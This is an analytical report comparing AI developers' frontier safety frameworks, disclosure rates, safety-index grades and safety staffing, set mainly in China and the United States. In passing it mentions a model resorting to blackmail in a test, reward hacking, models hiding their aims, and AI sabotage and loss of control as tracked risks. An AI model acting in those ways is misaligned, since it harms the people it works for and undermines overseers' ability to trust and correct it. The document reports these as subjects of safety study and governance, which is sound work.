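Three weeks into the analysis, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 75. Heron is now weaker than the strongest open model, so it drops to L1.

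| Situation | Strongest open model | Best hosted model | Model under review | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder first tests Heron | 60 | 80 | Heron, 72 | L2 |
| A rival publishes weights | 75 | 80 | Heron, 72 | L1 |
| Alder tests Heron's successor | 75 | 80 | Successor, 83 | L3 |
| A rival launches a better hosted model | 75 | 90 | Successor, 83 | L2 |

Heron can still find the same flaws in a bank's network, and nobody has added a safeguard, yet Alder can skip the red-line analysis and the committee vote. The standard assessment still applies, and so does the promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk, but Alder would skip the two steps most likely to reveal such a risk.

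The drop from L2 to L1 has a reasonable defence. Criminals can already download the model that scores 75, so withholding Heron would deny them very little.

The successor's drop from L3 to L2 is harder to defend. The successor scores 83, eight points above any model criminals can download, and the new hosted model doesn't change that gap. The hosted model scores 90, but its developer can filter requests and close accounts, so its availability does little to reduce the harm Alder would cause by giving its own model away. At L2, Alder would still have to do a red-line analysis, but it would no longer be explicitly required to have a documented safety margin.

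Real comparisons would also be less clear. If repeating the test could move a score by four points, Alder couldn't be sure that Heron is weaker than the rival. Two models with similar scores may be good at different things, and one might run on much cheaper computers. Because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, it can consider such differences, but it can also choose the answer that suits it.

### The American frameworks

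The four American documents start from whether a model could do something dangerous enough to require particular safeguards. The table gives the version of each document described, because companies amend them often and some clauses may have changed since.

| Company and version | Main risks | What calls for stronger action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Capability thresholds, with the overall case for safety set out in risk reports | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
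| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" or "Critical" capability | Company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misaligned models | "Critical Capability Levels" | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model would enable a defined catastrophe | Senior leadership |

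Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Versions before 2026 used AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. Version 3.0 relies more on a published roadmap of safety goals and on regular risk reports, in which Anthropic explains the dangers of its models and why it considers its safeguards adequate.

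OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before launching it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, whereas Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation the same year and DeepSeek now includes it too.

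Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a serious threat without safeguards. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for its safety before an external launch. Version 3 extended this review to some large internal uses of models that can speed up AI research. Such a model might cause harm even if the company never releases it.

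Meta's 2025 framework starts from possible catastrophes, such as an attack that takes over a well-defended corporate network, and sorts models by whether they would enable one. It has no category for loss of control. Meta replaced it with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework when it launched the hosted model Muse Spark in 2026.

Meta's 2025 document is the closest American counterpart to DeepSeek's in that Meta was then publishing the weights of its main models. But DeepSeek's policy distinguishes more clearly between weights and a hosted service. The other American companies rarely release the weights of their strongest models, so they had less reason to write rules for such releases.

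### How the promises to pause weakened

Anthropic made the clearest early promise. In its first policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The October 2024 version kept the basic rule but added an exception in a footnote. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little risk. If it did, it would also publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

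In Version 3.0, Anthropic went further by separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it dropped its general promise to pause on its own. It now commits to delaying development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, so the commitment would not apply if it saw the same risk while in second place.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their influence over safety research and policy. It also argues that one company cannot achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting model weights from a hostile state.

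Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's regular reports partly address this concern because they require the company to explain itself more often, but disclosing a danger, even frankly, does not oblige anyone to stop.

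OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, barred it from launching a model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, and from further developing one that remained "critical". The April 2025 version still requires OpenAI to have safeguards for High capability and to halt development at Critical capability until it has specified adequate protections. But OpenAI may adjust the framework's requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

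OpenAI's own conditions for this exception require it to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised another change in the same version, which narrowed the requirement to test fine-tuned models, meaning those trained further for a particular purpose.

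The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in May 2024, left the company a choice if a model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready. It could put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols. In February 2025 the company added that it might not adopt the framework's measures unless other developers adopted similar ones, because one company's safeguards protect society only if others have them too. This is true of some dangers, but Google would still have created the danger if one of its models were stolen or misused.

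Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk and not to release one that posed a "high" risk until safeguards lowered the risk. From the start, a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta could argue that its model was no longer critical if a rival's offered the same help.

The text companies signed at Seoul has no exception for competitors. A company with a looser clause can still stop. 刘 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training work for safety reasons in the autumn of 2026, after they had loosened their frameworks. Under the current wording, though, such restraint depends more on what the leadership decides at the time.

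### When competitors set the standard

DeepSeek's tiers and the American exceptions rest on the same idea, that a developer should consider how much danger it adds to what already exists. OpenAI has to decide to use its exception and announce that it has done so, but DeepSeek's tiers move whenever a competitor releases a better model, with no separate decision or announcement. The reasons given on a model card might reveal the change, but only if DeepSeek explains which models it compared against and when.

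There is good reason to consider competitors' models, because a company that withholds a model weaker than one already available gives up the benefits of release and prevents very little harm. DeepSeek argues that open weights help researchers examine models and let defenders run them on their own machines. Its rule also becomes stricter when DeepSeek is ahead. If its own previous model is the strongest open one, any new model that matches or beats it in a risk area must go through the L2 process.

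The least careful developer could end up setting the standard for everyone. In the example, Alder relaxed its treatment of Heron because a rival had released a stronger model. Nothing required that rival to have a framework or to have tested its model. If several companies use similar rules, one careless release could loosen the requirements at all of them within days.

An L1 release never raises the highest score among open models, since it is weaker than the leader by definition. This limits the damage, but a second dangerous model might still be cheaper to run, better in another language, or easier to retrain. It also makes the danger harder to contain later, because a platform that agreed to take down the first model would now have two to find. DeepSeek's requirement to record cumulative contributions could catch these risks if its staff take it seriously for L1 models.

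Relative tiers would be much safer if every model also had to pass a fixed test for harm. DeepSeek could, for instance, run the red-line analysis on any model above a set capability, whatever its tier. The comparison with rivals would then determine only how much extra scrutiny a model gets, and a competitor's carelessness could not exempt it from the basic check. The American frameworks are closer to this design because they start from fixed capability thresholds, but their exceptions reduce this advantage.

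### The Chinese developers without a framework

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun have no known published framework comparable with DeepSeek's. Whether Z.ai has one is disputed. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy as China's first frontier-risk policy designed specifically for open weights, so a more general policy could have come earlier.

Alibaba and Tencent recently announced a narrower measure, according to Guancha. They said they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. This could make an open release safer, because it is harder to restore a capability the model lacks than to remove its refusals. But outsiders can't infer from this what either company would do about biological weapons or loss of control, or which test result would make it withhold a model.

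A company without a published framework may still test for severe risks. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, with no details of its scope or timing. Experts quoted in the report said that the Chinese authorities' vigilance about AI risks encouraged companies to keep such information private, for fear of damaging market confidence. By contrast, said Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, publishing risk assessments also helps OpenAI and Anthropic raise money. It was therefore a notable change when DeepSeek published a policy fifteen months later, even though the document stayed on its website for only a day.

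## What companies disclose and how experts grade them

Companies describe what they intend to do in safety frameworks, and the test results they publish with their models give outsiders some idea of whether they did it. The main figures come from two 2026 studies. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted how often Chinese developers publish safety results, and the Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade nine companies. SemiAnalysis found very little disclosure, but it did not count American releases for comparison. The panel graded four of the five American companies above all three Chinese companies, but it graded the fifth, xAI, below two of those three.

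### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Reuters reported the results on 9 October, and China Economic Review summarised them in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis counted a release as having safety test results only if its developer had published a specific result for that version of the model. Antipov (2026) explained in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that the result could concern harmful answers, attempts to get around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

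| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A matching safety result by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matching result only after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A matching result, timing unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
| Some disclosure, but no matching result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The first three rows add up to the 31 releases, or 3.6%, in the headlines. The 6 and the 13 were calculated by subtraction, and their labels are the most likely interpretation of the totals.

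When results came late, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Six weeks is plenty of time for people to download an open-weight model before they can see the results.

The nine results available at launch were also thin. Only four covered behavioural safety (how the model acts when people use it), and only three included tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of these capabilities. Most of the companies that published on time therefore told outsiders little about these severe risks, which are the main focus of safety frameworks.

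Antipov's headline, that China threw out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, goes well beyond the evidence because SemiAnalysis counted only what companies published.

### What the percentages can't show

The count weights every release equally. Nine companies made 857 releases, an average of about 95 each, or roughly one every three weeks since the start of 2021, so few of these can have been flagship models.

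Suppose Alder released 40 models over the same period. Two were flagships, including Heron, and Alder published full safety results for both on launch day. It published none for the other 38, which were small translation models, compressed copies and minor updates. Alder's rate would be 5%, even though it had published results for every model that could help someone attack a bank. A rival that released two flagships and published results for one would score 50%. Weighting each release by its capability or number of users would make the comparison fairer.

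The early years also pull the average down, because in 2021, before ChatGPT, few developers anywhere published safety results with a model. But old and minor models can't fully explain the low average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are recent and improving fast, yet 93% of those in the count had no published safety results either.

Private testing is harder to account for. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in late 2025, its system card (the document describing the model) mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company appeared to have done none, but acknowledged that it might have kept the results private. This is realistic, given the earlier report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated frontier risks that September.

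Chinese developers must also register public AI services with the authorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, in its review of 2024, describes a process that resembles licensing and includes tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. SemiAnalysis would see the results only if a company also published them, so the 813 models were not necessarily untested. However, these tests have little to do with weapons or loss of control.

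Other organisations can also publish results. In 2026 CAICT, the government think tank that collects reports on the AIIA Commitments, invited companies to register models for safety assessments in June and July. Certificates and public results were to follow (see *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in the newsletter ChinAI). A certificate is less informative than a score and might not meet SemiAnalysis's requirement of a specific result for a specific version. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 would be more likely to meet it, but it appeared on 25 November, ten weeks after the count ended.

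The biggest gap is that no comparable count of American releases seems to exist. OpenAI and Google also release small models, specialised tools and minor updates, so their rates under the same rules would probably be far below 100%. Public results are rare in China, at 3.6%, but without an American count it is unclear how much rarer they are than in the United States.

### Five companies in ten

A different figure makes Chinese disclosure look much better. In *Nathan Goes to China*, a *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode about a two-week trip in July 2026, the American host Nathan Labenz said that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. The number appears to come from *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, which Concordia AI released on 14 July and the episode lists as a source.

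The two figures, half of companies and 3.6% of releases, can both be right because a company counts as a publisher once it has published one evaluation, however many other models it has released without one. If Alder had published results for Heron alone, it would count as a publisher even though only 2.5% of its releases had published results. SemiAnalysis's 31 results are more than enough for five companies to have published at least one each.

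The two figures also cover different periods. Concordia AI's covers July 2025 to June 2026, while SemiAnalysis's goes back to 2021, so a company that began publishing last year would look far better in the first. The most likely explanation for both figures is that about half of the leading Chinese developers now publish some results, but only for the occasional model. That is progress, though someone choosing between two particular models would usually still find no results for either.

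### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is better suited to comparing countries, because the same reviewers graded American and Chinese companies on the same criteria. The July edition was the fourth. It used 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws.
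- Current harms (9): scores on public safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4): how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs severe risks.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival.
- Governance and accountability (4): company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
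- Information sharing (10): published technical details, voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on regulation.

The institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven specialists in AI research and governance then reviewed the evidence, among them Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. They graded each company from A to F in every domain and explained their grades in writing. The final score is the average of these grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0.

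Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so a company can't earn an A just by being more careful than its rivals. The institute kept 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition to make changes visible over time. It uses the survey to fill gaps in the public record, for instance on outside testing before release. The institute says it gives existential safety its own domain because prominent researchers consider planning for such risks urgent, even though the leading governance frameworks do not address it explicitly.

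The grades are harder to check because reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company with a C might have received seven Cs, or several As and several Fs from reviewers who disagree about what matters.

### The July 2026 grades

| Company | Country | Score | July 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
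| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) covered evidence up to 8 November 2025. Since that edition, four companies have dropped a grade or more and only Meta has risen. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

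Some of these changes may be tiny. The letters appear to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, 0.02 short of a C+, and Meta's 1.32 just reaches a D+. The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are larger. If the winter grades used the same boundaries, a D meant at least 1.0, so xAI has lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53.

The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, could also have raised or lowered some scores without any change in a company's behaviour. For example, reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" under a heading added since the winter.

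The 0.01 difference between Z.ai's and Alibaba's scores is too small to be meaningful. If the domains count equally and all seven reviewers graded each one, a single reviewer changing one grade from D to C would move a company's overall score by more than 0.01.

The domain grades are more informative about how the companies differ.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
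|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- |

The risk assessment grades are the closest substitute for the missing American baseline. Reviewers look at each company's current flagship models, so minor releases don't distort the result, and they consider the tests a company has carried out, regardless of what it has promised. All three Chinese companies failed, while the five American companies received grades from C+ to D-. This suggests a real difference in documented testing between the countries, though xAI is much closer to the Chinese companies than to Anthropic.

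On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI. Converted to points, the letter grades average roughly 1.5 for the American companies and 1.4 for the Chinese ones, so the national gap almost disappears. This domain draws partly on benchmarks that outsiders can run. The institute noted that Alibaba's results were stronger than expected.

The institute now agrees with METR that Z.ai has no published safety framework, although its November 2025 table indicated otherwise. It gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- in this domain anyway, explaining that their ratings largely reflect China's regulations.

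Existential safety was the industry's weakest domain. Reviewers questioned whether methods for reading a model's internal workings or its written reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". Meta, xAI and all three Chinese companies got an F, and the other three companies scored only slightly higher.

### Do two companies carry the American average?

Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average "almost single-handedly", and that without them most of the reported safety gap between the countries would disappear. (Anthropic sponsored the episode.) Labenz was referring to tests of models, but the claim can also be checked against the index.

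| Group | Average score | Lead over the Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| All five American companies | 1.78 | 1.04 |
| Without Anthropic and OpenAI | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| Without Google DeepMind as well | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| All three Chinese companies | 0.74 | |

Removing Anthropic and OpenAI from the average American grade closes about 44% of the gap with the Chinese average. Removing Google DeepMind as well closes about three-quarters of it.

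This calculation also favors Labenz's argument, because removing the best companies from only the higher-scoring group will nearly always narrow the gap. If we remove the top company from each country, the American average is 1.57 and the Chinese average is 0.67, so the gap is still 0.90. The medians are 2.01 for the American companies and 0.87 for the Chinese ones, and they don't depend on how far ahead the leaders are.

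Still, Labenz is right that a national average hides large differences between companies. Anthropic's score is 2.01 points above xAI's, nearly twice the gap between the two countries' averages. The reviewers graded xAI below Z.ai and Alibaba, although the American average is higher. The Chinese scores are closer together, but there are only three of them. The index leaves out ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, and it is unknown whether they would raise or lower the Chinese average.

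### Do the reviewers reward publication?

A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will do badly on the index, since reviewers can't give credit for work they don't know about. The index also has more indicators for information sharing than for any other domain. The small gap on current harms and the large one on risk assessment are what we would expect if Chinese companies were weaker mainly at documentation.

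They are also what we would expect if Chinese companies handled everyday harms about as well as American ones but did less about weapons and loss of control. The index can't distinguish between the two explanations. SemiAnalysis's finding that only three documents covered cyber or biological capabilities doesn't show which is right either, because it has the same limitation.

Publishing safety reports may also serve a company's own interests. The Chinese technology outlet Leikeji argues that American safety reports work as publicity because readers take a dangerous model to be an advanced one. It says Anthropic's report of a model resorting to blackmail in a test won more attention than a product launch would have. If this is right, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly reflects its marketing.

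A company's report can be good marketing and still be useful, because other researchers can repeat a published test and customers can ask why a rival has not run it. The reviewers also compared what companies said with what they did. They found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how those companies behaved commercially and on legislation.

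Open weights are also a kind of disclosure, since outsiders can test an open model far more freely than a hosted one. But they can test it only after release and at their own expense, so their tests don't replace the developer's.

### Companies that did not answer the survey

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey for the 2026 edition, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The five that answered took the top five places. Taking part is one of the 37 indicators, so companies that don't answer lose points directly. They can also lose points on other indicators, because the 34 questions cover matters that companies rarely publish, including their safety teams and whistleblowing policies.

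It is unclear how much of the ranking depends on whether companies answered the survey, because more careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Z.ai replied and Alibaba did not, yet their scores are almost identical, which suggests that replying does not by itself raise a score much. xAI had answered the previous survey, so its failure to answer this one could explain part of its fall. But the reviewers also faulted xAI because they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking its risk thresholds to release decisions.

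### Whose criteria?

Most of the criteria come from American and European debates about AI safety. The indicators for voluntary commitments include the Seoul Commitments, the EU code and reporting under a G7 process, though China is not in the G7. They omit the AIIA Commitments, which all three Chinese companies in the index have signed. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised.

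Yi Zeng is the only one of the seven reviewers who works at a Chinese institution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns probably make the reviewers stricter with every company, which may explain why none scored above a C+. This would affect the comparison between countries only if Chinese companies were weaker on the risks these reviewers worry about most, and the domain grades suggest they are.

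The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades but cautioned that it scores companies on self-governance and information sharing, norms that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Labenz's best guess is that setting standards in China is the government's job, and that a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. That would fit the focus on compliance that Graylin and colleagues saw at Chinese labs.

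The 2026 reviewers were not persuaded that this is enough, and described deferring entirely to the government as "complete passivity" for companies building highly advanced AI. The criticism is fair where the rules don't cover a danger, because then nobody is responsible for it. But where Chinese regulators require a test, the index may understate how much safety work a company does.

### What DeepSeek's policy would change

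The index's main recommendation to DeepSeek was to publish a full safety framework and governance structure. On 3 December, six months after the index's evidence cutoff, DeepSeek published a policy that covers much of this, so its F for safety frameworks is out of date.

A better grade there would raise DeepSeek's overall score only modestly. If reviewers gave the policy a C, the grade Google DeepMind received for its framework, and the six domains count equally, DeepSeek's total would rise from 0.47 to at most about 0.80. That would be a D-, ahead of xAI and just behind Alibaba, and the Chinese average would rise from 0.74 to 0.85. Credit for the new ethics committee could add a little more under governance.

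DeepSeek would gain more by following the policy, because the safety results it has promised in its model cards could improve its grades for risk assessment and information sharing as well. The reviewers might also reasonably give less credit for a document that disappeared from the company's website after a day.

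## Safety teams, money and where the research is done

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked in their safety teams. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". The American companies that answered described more teams and have published far more research. In China, universities and state-backed laboratories do most of the research on severe AI risks. In both countries, it is hard to tell how much of this work changes the models that companies release.

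### What companies say about their staff

The institute asked each company to list the teams that work mainly on technical safety research, describe the teams' work, and estimate how many full-time technical staff they have. It also asked them to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), from research on longer-term problems. Alibaba and xAI did not answer the survey, so their rows show what the institute and its reviewers found.

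| Company | Safety teams | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | No figure |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards and others | No figure |
| Google DeepMind | Apparently left blank | No figure |
| Meta | Preparedness, red-teaming and alignment; AI security | No figure |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |
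| Alibaba | A team for the Qwen models and a security team for the wider company | No figure |
| xAI | No evidence of a meaningful team | No figure |

Z.ai's Safety Center works on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention, classifiers that catch harmful content, and controls for the online service. By its own description, it does not work on alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). OpenAI's list of safety work includes longer-term projects, such as automating alignment research and studying whether models hide their aims.

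Google DeepMind does have safety researchers, despite the blank answer. Its interpretability team publicly announced a change of strategy in December 2025.

The answers don't show what share of staff work on safety at any of these companies. Z.ai's "10+" is a minimum, and a list of teams gives little indication of how many people work on them. If Alder had eight safety teams, they could employ 24 people or 240. CAICT, which asked the AIIA signatories about their safety teams in 2025, may have better figures than those published.

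Alibaba's Qwen team and its security team probably protect different things. The Qwen team can change how the model behaves, which also helps people who download it. If the security team's work is mostly filtering, it can protect only the services Alibaba runs. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* described an Alibaba report that covered both kinds of measure, including alignment, red-teaming and tools for screening content.

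DeepSeek has an ethics committee and separate evaluation teams under its December policy, but it is unclear how many people work in them.

### ByteDance's new department

In October 2026, ByteDance made the clearest safety staffing announcement by a Chinese developer. Its research unit, Seed, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness and was recruiting 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Seed promised them computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams.

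ByteDance's new department covers the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and the risk of models helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It will also write specifications for how models should behave, train models to follow them, and monitor risks, according to an internal email described in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*. These plans are much closer to the work OpenAI and Anthropic list than to Z.ai's work on product safety.

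The change is partly a reorganisation. Caijing's *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) reported that ByteDance's existing Responsible AI team and some of its chat staff are moving into the department. The 10 new researchers are therefore only part of the team, whose total size is unknown.

The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, called Seed the first frontier AI laboratory in China with a standalone safety and alignment department. Z.ai already had its Safety Center, so the claim is true only if we exclude teams that work on product safety.

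ByteDance had also formed an "AI data and safety" department in August. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a unit that grew out of a global data team and mostly finds, generates, cleans and checks training data. Good data can make a model safer, but counting the whole department as safety staff would greatly inflate ByteDance's total.

### Teams that closed or merged

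OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised computing power. In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI.

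Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. It now lists a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, so the closure did not permanently end its safety work.

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also reported that one executive would run both. The departing head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was one of the two leaders OpenAI had named in its survey answer, which the institute published that month.

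The Financial Times then reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both accounts might be partly right if some staff moved and the team kept its name. It matters more whether the same number of people still do the assessments, but OpenAI has given no headcount that would show this.

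A merger can help if it gives safety researchers more influence over how the company trains its models, but it can also put them under pressure. If Alder's head of testing reported to the executive responsible for finishing Heron on time, a request for three more weeks might never reach the risk committee.

Yan Lin, the head of ByteDance's new department, reports to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. As at OpenAI, one research leader therefore now oversees both the people who build models and the people who check them. News reports nevertheless treated ByteDance's change as a step forward and OpenAI's as a retreat.

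American companies' greater openness also partly explains their longer record of closing safety teams. Outsiders may not notice when a company dissolves a team it never announced.

### Computing power and grants

Safety research needs computing power as well as people. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If this applies to the work being monitored, every 100 hours of computing now requires another 20 for the monitor, or about a sixth of the new total. This does not mean that OpenAI spends a fifth of all its computing power on safety. The overhead comes from running the monitor, whereas the computing power OpenAI promised the Superalignment team was for research.

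ByteDance promised "comparable" computing power but gave no figure, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether the promise is kept. The Superalignment case is a good reason to wait for evidence that the researchers have received the computing power.

Some American companies also pay for research elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute lists these programmes:

- OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by Britain's AI Security Institute. It also has a $2 million budget for outside research on AI and mental health.
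- Anthropic funds and mentors outside researchers for four months through its Fellows Program.
- Google DeepMind has a safety research fund worth $5 million to $15 million a year, though this figure comes from a third-party website and is less certain.

OpenAI and Anthropic also give researchers credits to use their models, usually worth up to $1,000. The institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

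The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has committed a much larger sum, $25 billion, to health and "AI resilience", and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year. This could make it one of the largest funders of safety research, but it has not said how it will divide the money between severe risks and curing diseases.

Chinese developers help outside researchers by publishing their models' weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their deepest access for a few testing partners. DeepSeek also publishes checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Researchers can use them to study how a model's behaviour develops, which they can't do with $1,000 in credits for a closed model.

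### What the companies publish

The institute also counted technical safety papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models pursuing the wrong goals. It left out model cards and papers on hallucinations, where a model makes things up. The count runs through May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to May) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
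| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five American companies published 123 papers and the three Chinese companies 4. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote 114 of the American papers, or 93%. xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai published none, even though xAI is in the same country as the three leaders and can hire from the same pool of researchers.

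The gap is too large to be explained by the counting method alone, though the method may exaggerate it. The count builds on a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices. The institute added the Chinese companies and xAI later, and the count may have missed work that appeared only in Chinese.

Paper counts also leave out safety work done as engineering. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking (when an agent finds a way to score well without properly doing its task) and limits to the offensive cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi. The people who train the model can do such work, so neither company needs a separate research team for it.

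### Where China does its safety research

China produces far more safety research than these company totals suggest. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in Concordia AI's database rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Cognitive Revolution.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. China has already caught up if the number is near 50, but at 300 those countries would be producing five or six times as many papers as China. The range is wide because Labenz had no matching database for those countries.

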